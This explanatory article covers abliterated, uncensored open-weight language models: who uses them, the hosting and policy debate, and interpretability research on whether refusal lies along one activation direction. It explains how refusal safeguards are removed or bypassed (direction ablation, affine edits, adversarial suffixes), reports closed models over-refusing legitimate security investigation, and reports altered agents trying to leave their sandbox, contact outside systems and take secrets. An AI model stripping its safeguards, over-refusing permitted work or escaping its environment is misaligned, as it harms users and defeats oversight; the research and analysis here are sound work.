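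Sexual content is the best-documented use. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions and tags for keywords and found 3,446 models advertised for erotic role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, meaning help with breaking into systems. They also identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site with over 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. It later banned such prompts and began to remove them, but some users disguised theirs to get around the ban.

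Of the applications 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. The study classifies 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and thought most had harmless purposes. They put only 14 in their malicious category, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. The studies disagree partly because they define "malicious" differently. The 10a Labs definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so the 25% is a poor measure of criminal use.

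Security researchers have reason to want models that don't refuse, because testing a defense often requires reproducing an attack, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. The co-founder of the Abliteration service, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, says it should let defenders "move as fast as possible". Some security firms find such models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

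Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that advanced closed models refused to help the company investigate an intrusion into its servers by OpenAI's agents because they misclassified the work as an attack. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead. The case shows that over-refusal can obstruct legitimate work, but Jernite does not describe those models as abliterated, so it does not show that people need abliterated models to get around over-refusal. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many ordinary customers also complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity.

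Other users want to escape political censorship. What counts as unsafe depends partly on the country. Sokhansanj points out that Chinese rules treat some political subjects as sensitive that Western rules do not. One of the most popular models in the collection that Lin and colleagues studied is R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity retrained to answer questions on such subjects. Chinese models were the base for 55% of new uncensored models by the second quarter of 2025, up from 1% in early 2024. 10a Labs attributes this rise mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it doesn't necessarily reflect opposition to Chinese censorship.

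Researchers use abliterated models as well, since comparing an edited model with its original is a way to study what the edit changed.

The evidence that criminals and extremists use uncensored models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research bombing a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was advised to try Heretic. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most advertised applications, and the rest gave advice on building them.

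CBS News reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is only weak evidence that terrorists are not using them, since people can use the models in private.

### The argument over access

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that a language model is a way to process and retrieve information, much like a search engine, and that criminals' use of such models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He told WXXI News that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will be locked in forever.

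Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. He is most concerned about models encouraging users. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other social connection. His concern is a good reply to Weidmann's comparison, because a search engine does not praise the user's plan. It applies even if the model gives only information the user could have found elsewhere.

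It is harder to settle whether the information itself makes a difference. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 134 models, using 627 requests relevant to planning an attack. All 13 abliterated models failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). CBS News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. The test shows that abliteration makes models far more willing to help. It didn't measure whether anyone could act on the answers, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous they would make a user.

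Many unedited models also did badly. The National reports that 81 of the 134 models gave at least one complete answer. Self-declared terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for people who claimed to be safety researchers. Someone willing to lie can therefore sometimes get help without an abliterated model, but would still face many more refusals.

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted by SC Media, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The prediction may well be right, but the comparison assumes that the original model had something like a conscience and that abliteration removed it, and a drop in refusals doesn't show this.

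Weidmann's complaint about companies is strongest where reasonable people disagree, as they do about politics and sexual content, and much weaker for help with a mass killing. But deleting a general refusal direction suppresses both kinds of refusal, so someone who wants a model that talks freely about politics may also get one that helps plan an attack. His point about power depends on how capable open models are. If they catch up with the best closed models, wide access will spread more power, including to people who want to misuse it.

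### Hosting rules and law

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models at NCITE's invitation. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said it was frightening "how readily available" such software was on what he called a kind of black market. Anyone can in fact find these models on a mainstream website.

US federal law does not require developers to build particular safeguards into their models. According to Gizmodo, the Trump administration introduced a framework in August 2026 under which the largest developers would voluntarily submit new models for a safety check, but it exempts open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

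A bill in Congress would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the terrorism risks of AI every year for six years. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that these assessments would only monitor threats, because the bill places no duties on developers. Among the institutions it reviewed, GNET found real enforcement power only at the European Union's AI Office, which can demand access to models and impose fines. However, the office does not govern terrorism as a specific risk.

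For now, much depends on the sites that host the models. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. About 17% of the models in their study carried a warning that they were not for all audiences. Jernite told CBS News in October 2026 that Hugging Face moderates continuously and regularly acts on models that break its content policy.

Tech Against Terrorism asks hosts to keep abliterated models that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access, according to The National. It also wants developers, before releasing a model, to test how easily people can remove its safeguards. It urges governments to treat the circulation of abliterated models as a major national-security concern.

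Jernite called some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research and said they could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also argued that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", since refusals can block useful work. That is true, but it does not rule out the proposal to restrict only models that fail a test. Deciding what the test should measure is harder. If it counts only how often a model complies with harmful requests, nearly every successfully abliterated model will fail, whatever people use it for.

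Removing models from one site may not achieve much either. An account responsible for 11% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study disappeared from Hugging Face after the company collected its data, but 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models still circulate. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. Removals would have more effect if they reached the accounts that do most of the copying, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. But others could take over the copying, and Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep Heretic available in case platforms take abliterated models down.

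## Is refusal really a single direction?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) has a title that can be read as a claim about control or about representation. The claim about control is that changing the activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. The claim about representation is that everything the activations contain about refusing, including the reason for it, lies along that direction. The paper's experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence for the second, because a model may contain information about refusal that doesn't need to change for the behavior to change.

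### A drawing in two dimensions

In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, each point represents a model's activation on one request. Harmless requests are at (0, 0), requests for help with a crime at (2, 2), requests for hate speech at (2, 0), and requests for something the model can't do at (2, −2). The model refuses whenever the horizontal coordinate is greater than 1.5. The vertical coordinate affects only the reason it gives.

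Each kind of refusal then has its own direction, an arrow from (0, 0) to its point. The first and last arrows are at right angles, since 2 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 0. The average of the three is the horizontal arrow (2, 0). Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The average has a similarity of 0.71 with both the first and last arrows, even though those two have a similarity of 0 with each other.

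Deleting the horizontal direction moves the three points to (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2). The model then refuses none of them, but their heights don't change. One dimension controls refusal in this model, but representing the different kinds of refusal takes two. If we instead delete the crime arrow's direction, the crime requests move to (0, 0) but the impossible ones stay at (2, −2), where the model still refuses them. Adding either outer arrow to a harmless request moves it 2 units to the right, so the model refuses it either way but gives a different reason for each arrow.

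The number of dimensions refusal takes up depends on how many independent directions it needs, not on how many coordinates each direction uses. The vector (0.71, 0.71) has two equal entries, yet it is one direction, and if we turn the axes by 45 degrees it becomes (1, 0). *Refusal Steering* (2025) examines a vector that steers refusal in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vector's entries decrease gradually in size instead of dropping sharply after the first few, and the paper takes this as a sign that refusal is spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in one direction. That doesn't follow, because a single direction can have many sizable entries.

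### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector, initially random, to meet three goals: deleting it should stop refusals, deleting it should barely change replies to harmless requests, and adding it should cause refusal. For each goal, they measured how far the model's output was from a target reply, then repeatedly changed the vector to reduce the total error. The three goals are much like the criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidate directions.

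The tests covered models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Deleting the optimized direction suppressed refusal about as well as deleting the mean difference, but lowered TruthfulQA scores less. The smallest Gemma model's score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 with the optimized direction and to 47.8 with the mean difference. Across seven models, the optimized direction reduced the loss by about 40% on average. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark probably came from how they estimated the direction, not from the loss of refusal itself.

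The researchers then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It starts from a set of arrows b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative

With two arrows, the cone is the wedge between them. With three, it contains every direction from the corner of a room into the room. The cone excludes negative amounts because they could work against refusal.

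Wollschläger and colleagues optimized the directions at each cone's edges along with random directions between them, then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and deleted them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in small models. In the smallest Gemma model, going beyond four dimensions brought no further gain. Larger models may support more dimensions because their activations are longer, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

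A model can have a cone of infinitely many refusal directions even if it has only one way of refusing. The model in the drawing decides whether to refuse by horizontal position alone, yet the wedge between (2, 2) and (2, −2) is a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions. Every arrow in the wedge points partly to the right, so adding a long enough one causes refusal. Deleting any of these directions from the average harmful activation, (2, 0), leaves a horizontal position of 1 or less, which is too low for refusal.

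The same explanation works less well in five dimensions. If a single direction controlled refusal and ran through the middle of the cone, each edge would have a similarity of only 0.45 with it, and deleting an edge would remove only a fifth of the signal. A working five-dimensional cone is therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than a two-dimensional one, though the weak results near the limit make it less convincing.

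### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

It is tempting to treat directions at right angles as separate mechanisms, because deleting one leaves the component along the other unchanged. If r · v = 0, then

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

Deleting one direction leaves the others unchanged only until the next layer. Later components take the whole activation as input and can turn a signal along one direction into a signal along another. Suppose a component adds three times the first coordinate to the second, so that (1, 1) becomes (1, 4). If we set the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the component receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4, even though we changed only the first.

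In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference and found that deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if deleting either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

The researchers penalized such changes during optimization and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the mean difference and of each other. Deleting any one of them suppressed refusal more than deleting a random direction did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In the smallest Gemma model, deleting more of these directions together worked better, and deleting four worked better than deleting the mean difference alone. Deleting several mean-difference directions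 from different layers produced no such improvement.

This is the best evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. Prompts can affect at least one of these directions. Adversarial suffixes trained to suppress the first one got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. That doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts. Part of the method is also circular, because the researchers used the mean-difference direction to produce the target replies and then optimized every other direction to reproduce them. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also checked independence only at the last token of the prompt, so two directions that pass the check could still interact while the model writes its reply.

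Dividing up the harmful prompts is another way to get several directions. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) did this in *SOM Directions are Better than One* using self-organizing maps, which are sets of reference points that training spreads across a cloud of data. They prove that a single-point map settles arbitrarily close to the cloud's average, so the mean difference is a special case. With several points, each settles in a different part of the cloud, and subtracting the harmless average from each gives one direction per point.

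Young reports that deleting several of these directions suppressed refusal better than deleting one, but this doesn't show that refusal needs them all. Deleting both outer arrows in the drawing would stop all refusals by moving every point to (0, 0), but deleting only the horizontal direction would also stop them, and it would preserve the points' heights. Harmful prompts also differ in subject, so some of the extra directions may represent topics.

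Young also describes a result by Pan and colleagues that falls between the two views. In Llama 3 8B, they found one dominant direction that governed refusal, and smaller directions at right angles to it that modulated refusal. One of the smaller directions was related to role-play.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and unqualified professional advice. Others covered requests that were incomplete, had no determinable answer, required abilities the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. The remaining kind was over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers computed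 a mean difference from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime were very close, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with a general safety direction and −0.06 with the over-refusal direction. Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind usually had a similarity above 0.95, so these differences aren't just noise from small samples.

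The directions seem to reflect something about the reason for declining, beyond the topic of the prompt. The researchers found that every kind of refusal covered many subjects, and then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal. When they turned harmful requests into requests beyond the model's abilities and steered Gemma with the resulting direction, the number of replies that cited its nature or abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewritings produced smaller shifts, and two produced none.

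Adding almost any of the directions had the same main effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. By design, the unedited models refused half of each group. At high strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups. That alone would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any strong push towards refusal makes the model refuse everything.

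The results at lower strengths are more informative. At moderate strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to reach nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. So the directions differ in how much strength they need to cause refusal, but they cause similar over-refusal. The clear exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed refusals.

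The wording of the refusals depended more on which direction was added. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal from an old woman and added the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it replied that, as an AI, it wasn't capable of stealing. When they added the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand. In the other two models, adding a non-safety direction often still produced a safety refusal.

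Deleting a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues deleted a safety direction from Gemma, it no longer refused any test requests about hate speech or crime. It still declined 34% to 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests, all of which it had declined before. Some of what produces these refusals must lie outside the safety direction, but deleting it also stopped more than half of them, so the overlap is large.

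Deleting the direction for a single kind often reversed few refusals when the researchers tested the model on all kinds together. In Gemma, no single-kind direction reversed more than about 14% of refusals. A direction built from an even mix of all 11 kinds reversed 46% on average, which fits the drawing, where the average direction does what the outer ones can't. The paper's summary reports 70% to 87% for the mixed direction across the three models, but its detailed results give those figures for directions built from differently chosen prompts. The even mix averaged 35% in Qwen and 38% in Llama, and in both models at least one single-kind direction did better.

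Some of these failures may occur because the deleted direction is a poor estimate of what different kinds of refusal share. Two of the directions for Gemma were estimated from prompts in the same safety dataset, selected in different ways. Deleting one reversed 2.5% of safety and policy refusals, while deleting the other reversed 95.7%.

To look for shared parts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished refused requests from harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The rest appeared on only some lists, including features for requests to transcribe audio or to harass someone.

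This supports their view that different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, with additional features for particular kinds. However, ten of the 11 kinds were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts, which may have increased the overlap. The meaning of the core features is also unclear. GPT-4 labeled one of them as malware and doxxing requests on one set of prompts, and as requests to translate or transcribe attached media on another.

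### Measuring from a point other than zero

Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero also shifts harmless activations. In the earlier example, their average component was 0.5, and that of harmful ones was 2. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose measuring from the harmless average instead. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant sets the starting point. With r as the full-length mean difference, their edit is

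x′ = x − (component of x along r) + (component of the harmless average along r) + αr

In the example, the new component is 0.5 + 1.5α, whatever it was before. Setting α to 0 gives the harmless average, and setting it to 1 gives the harmful one.

In a model with a recurrent architecture rather than a transformer, ordinary ablation produced gibberish, while the affine edit produced coherent text. The affine edit also controlled refusal in Llama 3 8B more reliably than adding a vector did, because the effect of adding a vector depends on how much of the refusal component is already present. So an ablation can fail because the editor chose the wrong reference point, even if refusal has only one dimension.

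This account still uses a single direction, which controls refusal imperfectly. Marshall and colleagues got the best results in Llama 3 8B with α values somewhat below 0 and above 1. They suggest that the vectors may be flawed, or that erasing refusal completely may require a nonlinear method.

In an extreme nonlinear case, harmful requests would form a ring around harmless ones, so the two averages would coincide and the mean difference would be zero. This can't be true of the safety refusals that the mean difference controls, but the boundary between refusing and answering could still be curved. Young notes that so far only visualizations suggest a nonlinear region.

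### How many dimensions does control need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about control directly in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that controls it reliably. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent.

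Researchers used three methods to extract one, two, three and five dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to cause or suppress refusals of harmful requests, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. One direction suppressed these refusals even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. Models seem to vary in this, since the edited Llama 2 models described earlier complied much less often under the default system prompt.

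When Wang and colleagues instead told a model to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, even five dimensions did not reliably control its refusals. Instructed refusal may depend on more dimensions, or the model may continue to draw on the instruction as it writes. The method may also partly explain the result. The researchers extracted the safety directions from requests alone, but extracted the directions for instructed refusal from requests followed by complete replies. The directions for instructed refusal may therefore represent text that contains a refusal better than they represent a decision to refuse. In Qwen, deleting three or more dimensions also made replies less coherent, which limits what can be concluded from the five-dimensional test.

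### What the edit removes

In many models, one well-chosen direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but it doesn't cover every kind of refusal. It also may not be enough in every model, since deleting a mean-difference direction left many refusals in Olmo 3.1 and Gemma 4. Those models may use more dimensions for refusal, but rescaled component outputs can also weaken the edit, and Young points out that later layers can partly make up for what it deletes.

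Models represent refusal with more than one direction. Different kinds of refusal have stable, distinct directions, and some refusals remain after the safety direction is removed. The number of separate mechanisms is less certain, because many of the directions that control refusal overlap or affect each other in later layers.

Abliteration in its original form deletes one dimension from each activation, but this removes something that several kinds of refusal share and leaves other parts of each intact. In Gemma, for example, deleting a safety direction also stopped many of the replies in which the model admitted that it couldn't do something. Without such replies, a model asked to transcribe a recording it can't hear may well make up the words, a problem unrelated to whether it avoids harm.

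This also limits what we can infer from the edit about a drive. Several unrelated reasons for declining could depend on one component, and deleting it would lower the refusal rate just as removing a single drive would.

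## What remains in the model once refusal is gone?

To tell whether an edit removed a drive, a gate or a style of reply, we need to know what the edited model still represents and how it behaves when there is nothing to refuse. Researchers know more about the representations than about the behavior.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of harmfulness and refusal at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it. The model has seen the whole request by either point, but without the markers, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%. The other two models they tested, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, also refused less often.

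Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the researchers focused on harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the request, the activations grouped these cases mainly by harmfulness. Harmless questions that a model refused, such as one about how to "strangle" financial options, generally had activations similar to those of other harmless questions. At the last marker, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them.

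The grouping is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal alone. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, but only 54.6% of those that Qwen2 answered. Qwen2 may therefore have answered some harmful requests because they did not trigger its harmfulness signal.

The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction at each place. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction could make Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction could make it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

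Harmfulness directions also varied more across kinds of risk than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other risks, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. We would expect this if the model detects different harms separately but refuses them all through a shared mechanism.

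To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

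This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgment of harm. When the researchers subtracted that direction on harmless requests, the model tended to answer "Certainly", which would literally mean that it now judged them harmful. More likely, subtracting the direction pushes the model towards agreement in general. This could hide a change of judgment on harmful requests, where "Certainly" is also the correct answer.

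In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test of the harmfulness direction. Adding the direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B, but an apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter test that compared the direction with random ones.

### What ablated models still recognize

Zhao and colleagues did not test an ablated model. They observed the groupings and the effects of adding directions in ordinary chat models. Subtracting the refusal direction is closer to ablation, but it pushes activations further than ablation does and lasts only while the model runs.

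The only permanently altered models in the study were fine-tuned on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then accepted new harmful requests, yet the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed. The refusal signal was similarly stable, so the training may have changed how the models responded to the signals rather than the signals themselves. Ablation deletes the refusal signal, so we can't assume it has the same effect.

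Reblitz-Richardson tested ablation directly by deleting one refusal direction from each of three models and measuring refusals of harmful requests before and after. Reblitz-Richardson also had each model judge 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Correct moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
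| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

After refusal was removed, a simple classifier trained on the activations could still distinguish moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy in all three models. The information was therefore still there, but because accuracy was 100% both before and after removal, the test could have missed a partial loss. It also can't show whether the model still uses the information. The models' moral judgments are better evidence of that, and in OLMo and Qwen, removing refusal changed those judgments no more than deleting random directions did.

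In Llama, by contrast, deleting the refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75% to 60% (from 36 to 29 correct answers out of 48), while deleting random directions left it at about 75%. At half strength, the ablation had already lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so the drop was not a by-product of refusing less. Llama seems to use something along the deleted direction to make moral judgments.

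Another experiment suggests why. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling money from an employer and one for help managing it honestly, and copied activations from one to the other only along directions that carry moral content. In OLMo, copying 16 of these directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the wider moral content added nothing. In Llama, the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal.

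OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while Llama's seem to draw on much of the information behind its moral judgments. The contrast may be less sharp than it appears, because at the earlier layer where the study measured Llama, OLMo's figures were 53% for judgment and 43% for refusal. The study also used only 42 pairs of requests for its main OLMo result.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested models on dilemmas about whom to save when not everyone can be saved. Newer chat models often decline to choose. The study applied Arditi and colleagues' method to four open models, which then refused less and gave answers closer to those of human respondents. The edit probably revealed preferences that the refusals had hidden, rather than improving the models' values.

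Ordinary models can also refuse while recognizing a good reason to help. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models from seven families to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule did not deserve obedience, but they often still declined. If refusal came from a drive to prevent harm, we would expect models to help more often when they recognize that a rule is unjust.

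### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

If abliteration removed only refusal, it should not affect decisions that never involve refusing. Fafuła (2026) tested this with stock-market predictions in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each received the same analysts' notes on 60 Polish companies for each of 18 weeks and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. Each model made every prediction five times, for 21,600 predictions in all. The original models never refused.

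The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, and the abliterated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than the original Qwen. Both versions of each model read the same notes, and the gaps also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain them. None of the models beat the market, so the added optimism did not reflect better forecasting.

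The models also had to write a sentence arguing against their own prediction. Abliteration lengthened this sentence by 4.0 words in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Both abliterated models used fewer words of uncertainty, such as "risk" and "doubt", and more words of concession, such as "although". Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Only the change in optimism confirmed a hypothesis Fafuła had fixed in advance, so the other findings are more tentative.

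Fafuła argues that a simple loss of inhibition can't explain the opposite shifts in confidence, because it should have made both models more confident. That seems right, but the study doesn't show that losing the refusal direction caused the changes, because it didn't compare the abliterated models with models given a random edit of the same size. Both abliterated models also came from a single publisher whose method is not fully public, and the study used one task, one language and one role.

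The extra optimism might be a loss of caution, which would fit the drive reading, but it might also be just a tendency to say yes. In Zhao and colleagues' test, subtracting the refusal direction pushed the model from "No" towards "Certainly" even on harmless requests. If abliteration has a similar effect, it could make a model more likely to answer many questions positively, including whether a share price will rise. Fafuła also suggests the shift may be towards general positivity.

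Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries about the edited models' enthusiasm for attack plans, but this is only anecdotal evidence of such a shift, since it comes with no comparison to how the original models discuss harmless plans. Developers train chat models to be friendly, so the edited models may just be responding in their usual manner to requests they would once have refused.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) come closer to testing for a tendency to hold back. They compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with their abliterated versions, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. They conclude that the originals gave less detailed and precise answers even when neither version refused. In a judge model's explanations for preferring one answer, the most common reasons were how usable the information was and how much the answer covered.

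The edit seems to remove some reticence as well as outright refusals. Either a drive to avoid harm or a refusal mechanism that partly activates on borderline requests could explain this. The second explanation is simpler, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to trigger the models' safety mechanisms. To separate the two, we would need the same comparison on requests that don't sound dangerous.

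Some side effects come from damage the edit does to the model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four programs that perform the edit. Scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K changed by +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points, depending on the program and the model. The largest drop is far greater than the fall on TruthfulQA that Arditi and colleagues found. When an edit does this much damage, we can't attribute other changes in the model's behavior to the loss of refusal.

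### Willingness and competence

A model that no longer refuses may still be unable to do what the user wants. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and competence separately in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for help with misuse. They then deleted a refusal direction from the activations while the models ran.

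Across three models and 10 unsafe requests, unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 replies (0.10) to 14 of 30 (0.47), but the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. A reply counted as unsafe if it did not refuse and contained procedural language. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so the compliance rate measures only willingness.

Removing refusals could not raise the security score much, because the original models refused only 17% of the tasks. At least two-thirds of the marks they lost were on tasks they attempted. Deleting the refusal direction reduced refusals on the security tasks to 11%, but deleting a random direction did the same and gave a score of 0.47. The small improvement may have little to do with refusal.

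David and Gervais also fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of legitimate security work. The average security score rose to 0.87, while unsafe compliance rose only to 0.13. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer scores well. Still, fine-tuning improved the models' security work without making them much more willing to help with misuse, whereas deleting the refusal direction mainly made them more willing.

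Once refusal is removed, the gap between what a model will attempt and what it can do well should be largest in weak models. When a capable model refuses something it knows how to do, removing the refusal gives the user access to that ability.

### Edited models as agents

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four models with their abliterated or otherwise uncensored versions on 30 legitimate security tasks. The models ran as agents, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of giving a single reply. They worked in an isolated environment, and each version attempted every task five times.

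| Model | Success, original | Success, altered | Altered runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0% | 3.3% |

The altered Gemma models did better than the originals, but apparently not because they refused less. The original 31B model never refused during these tasks, and the altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary programming. Tool failures ended 124 of the altered Llama model's 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original.

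Unsafe actions included trying to leave the isolated environment, contacting outside systems and taking secrets. They occurred in eight runs of the altered 26B Gemma model and five runs of the altered Llama model. The counts alone don't show that the edit caused these actions, and Llama's could be another result of its difficulty with the tools. An agent can also break the rules of its environment without harming a person.

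This study comes closest to testing whether abliterated models cause harm that nobody asked for, but it was not designed to do so. No direct test seems to have been published.

### Which reading fits best

The evidence best fits the view that refusal acts as a gate, separate from the model's judgment of harm. In OLMo and Qwen, deleting one direction stopped the refusals and left moral judgments about as accurate as before. Zhao and colleagues also found a signal of harmfulness that is largely separate from refusal and appears earlier in the prompt.

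Llama 3.1 is an exception, since the edit made its moral judgments worse and removed only about half of its refusals. Its refusal gate seems to share components with the rest of its moral reasoning. This overlap doesn't make the gate a drive, because judging that an act is wrong is different from being moved to avoid it.

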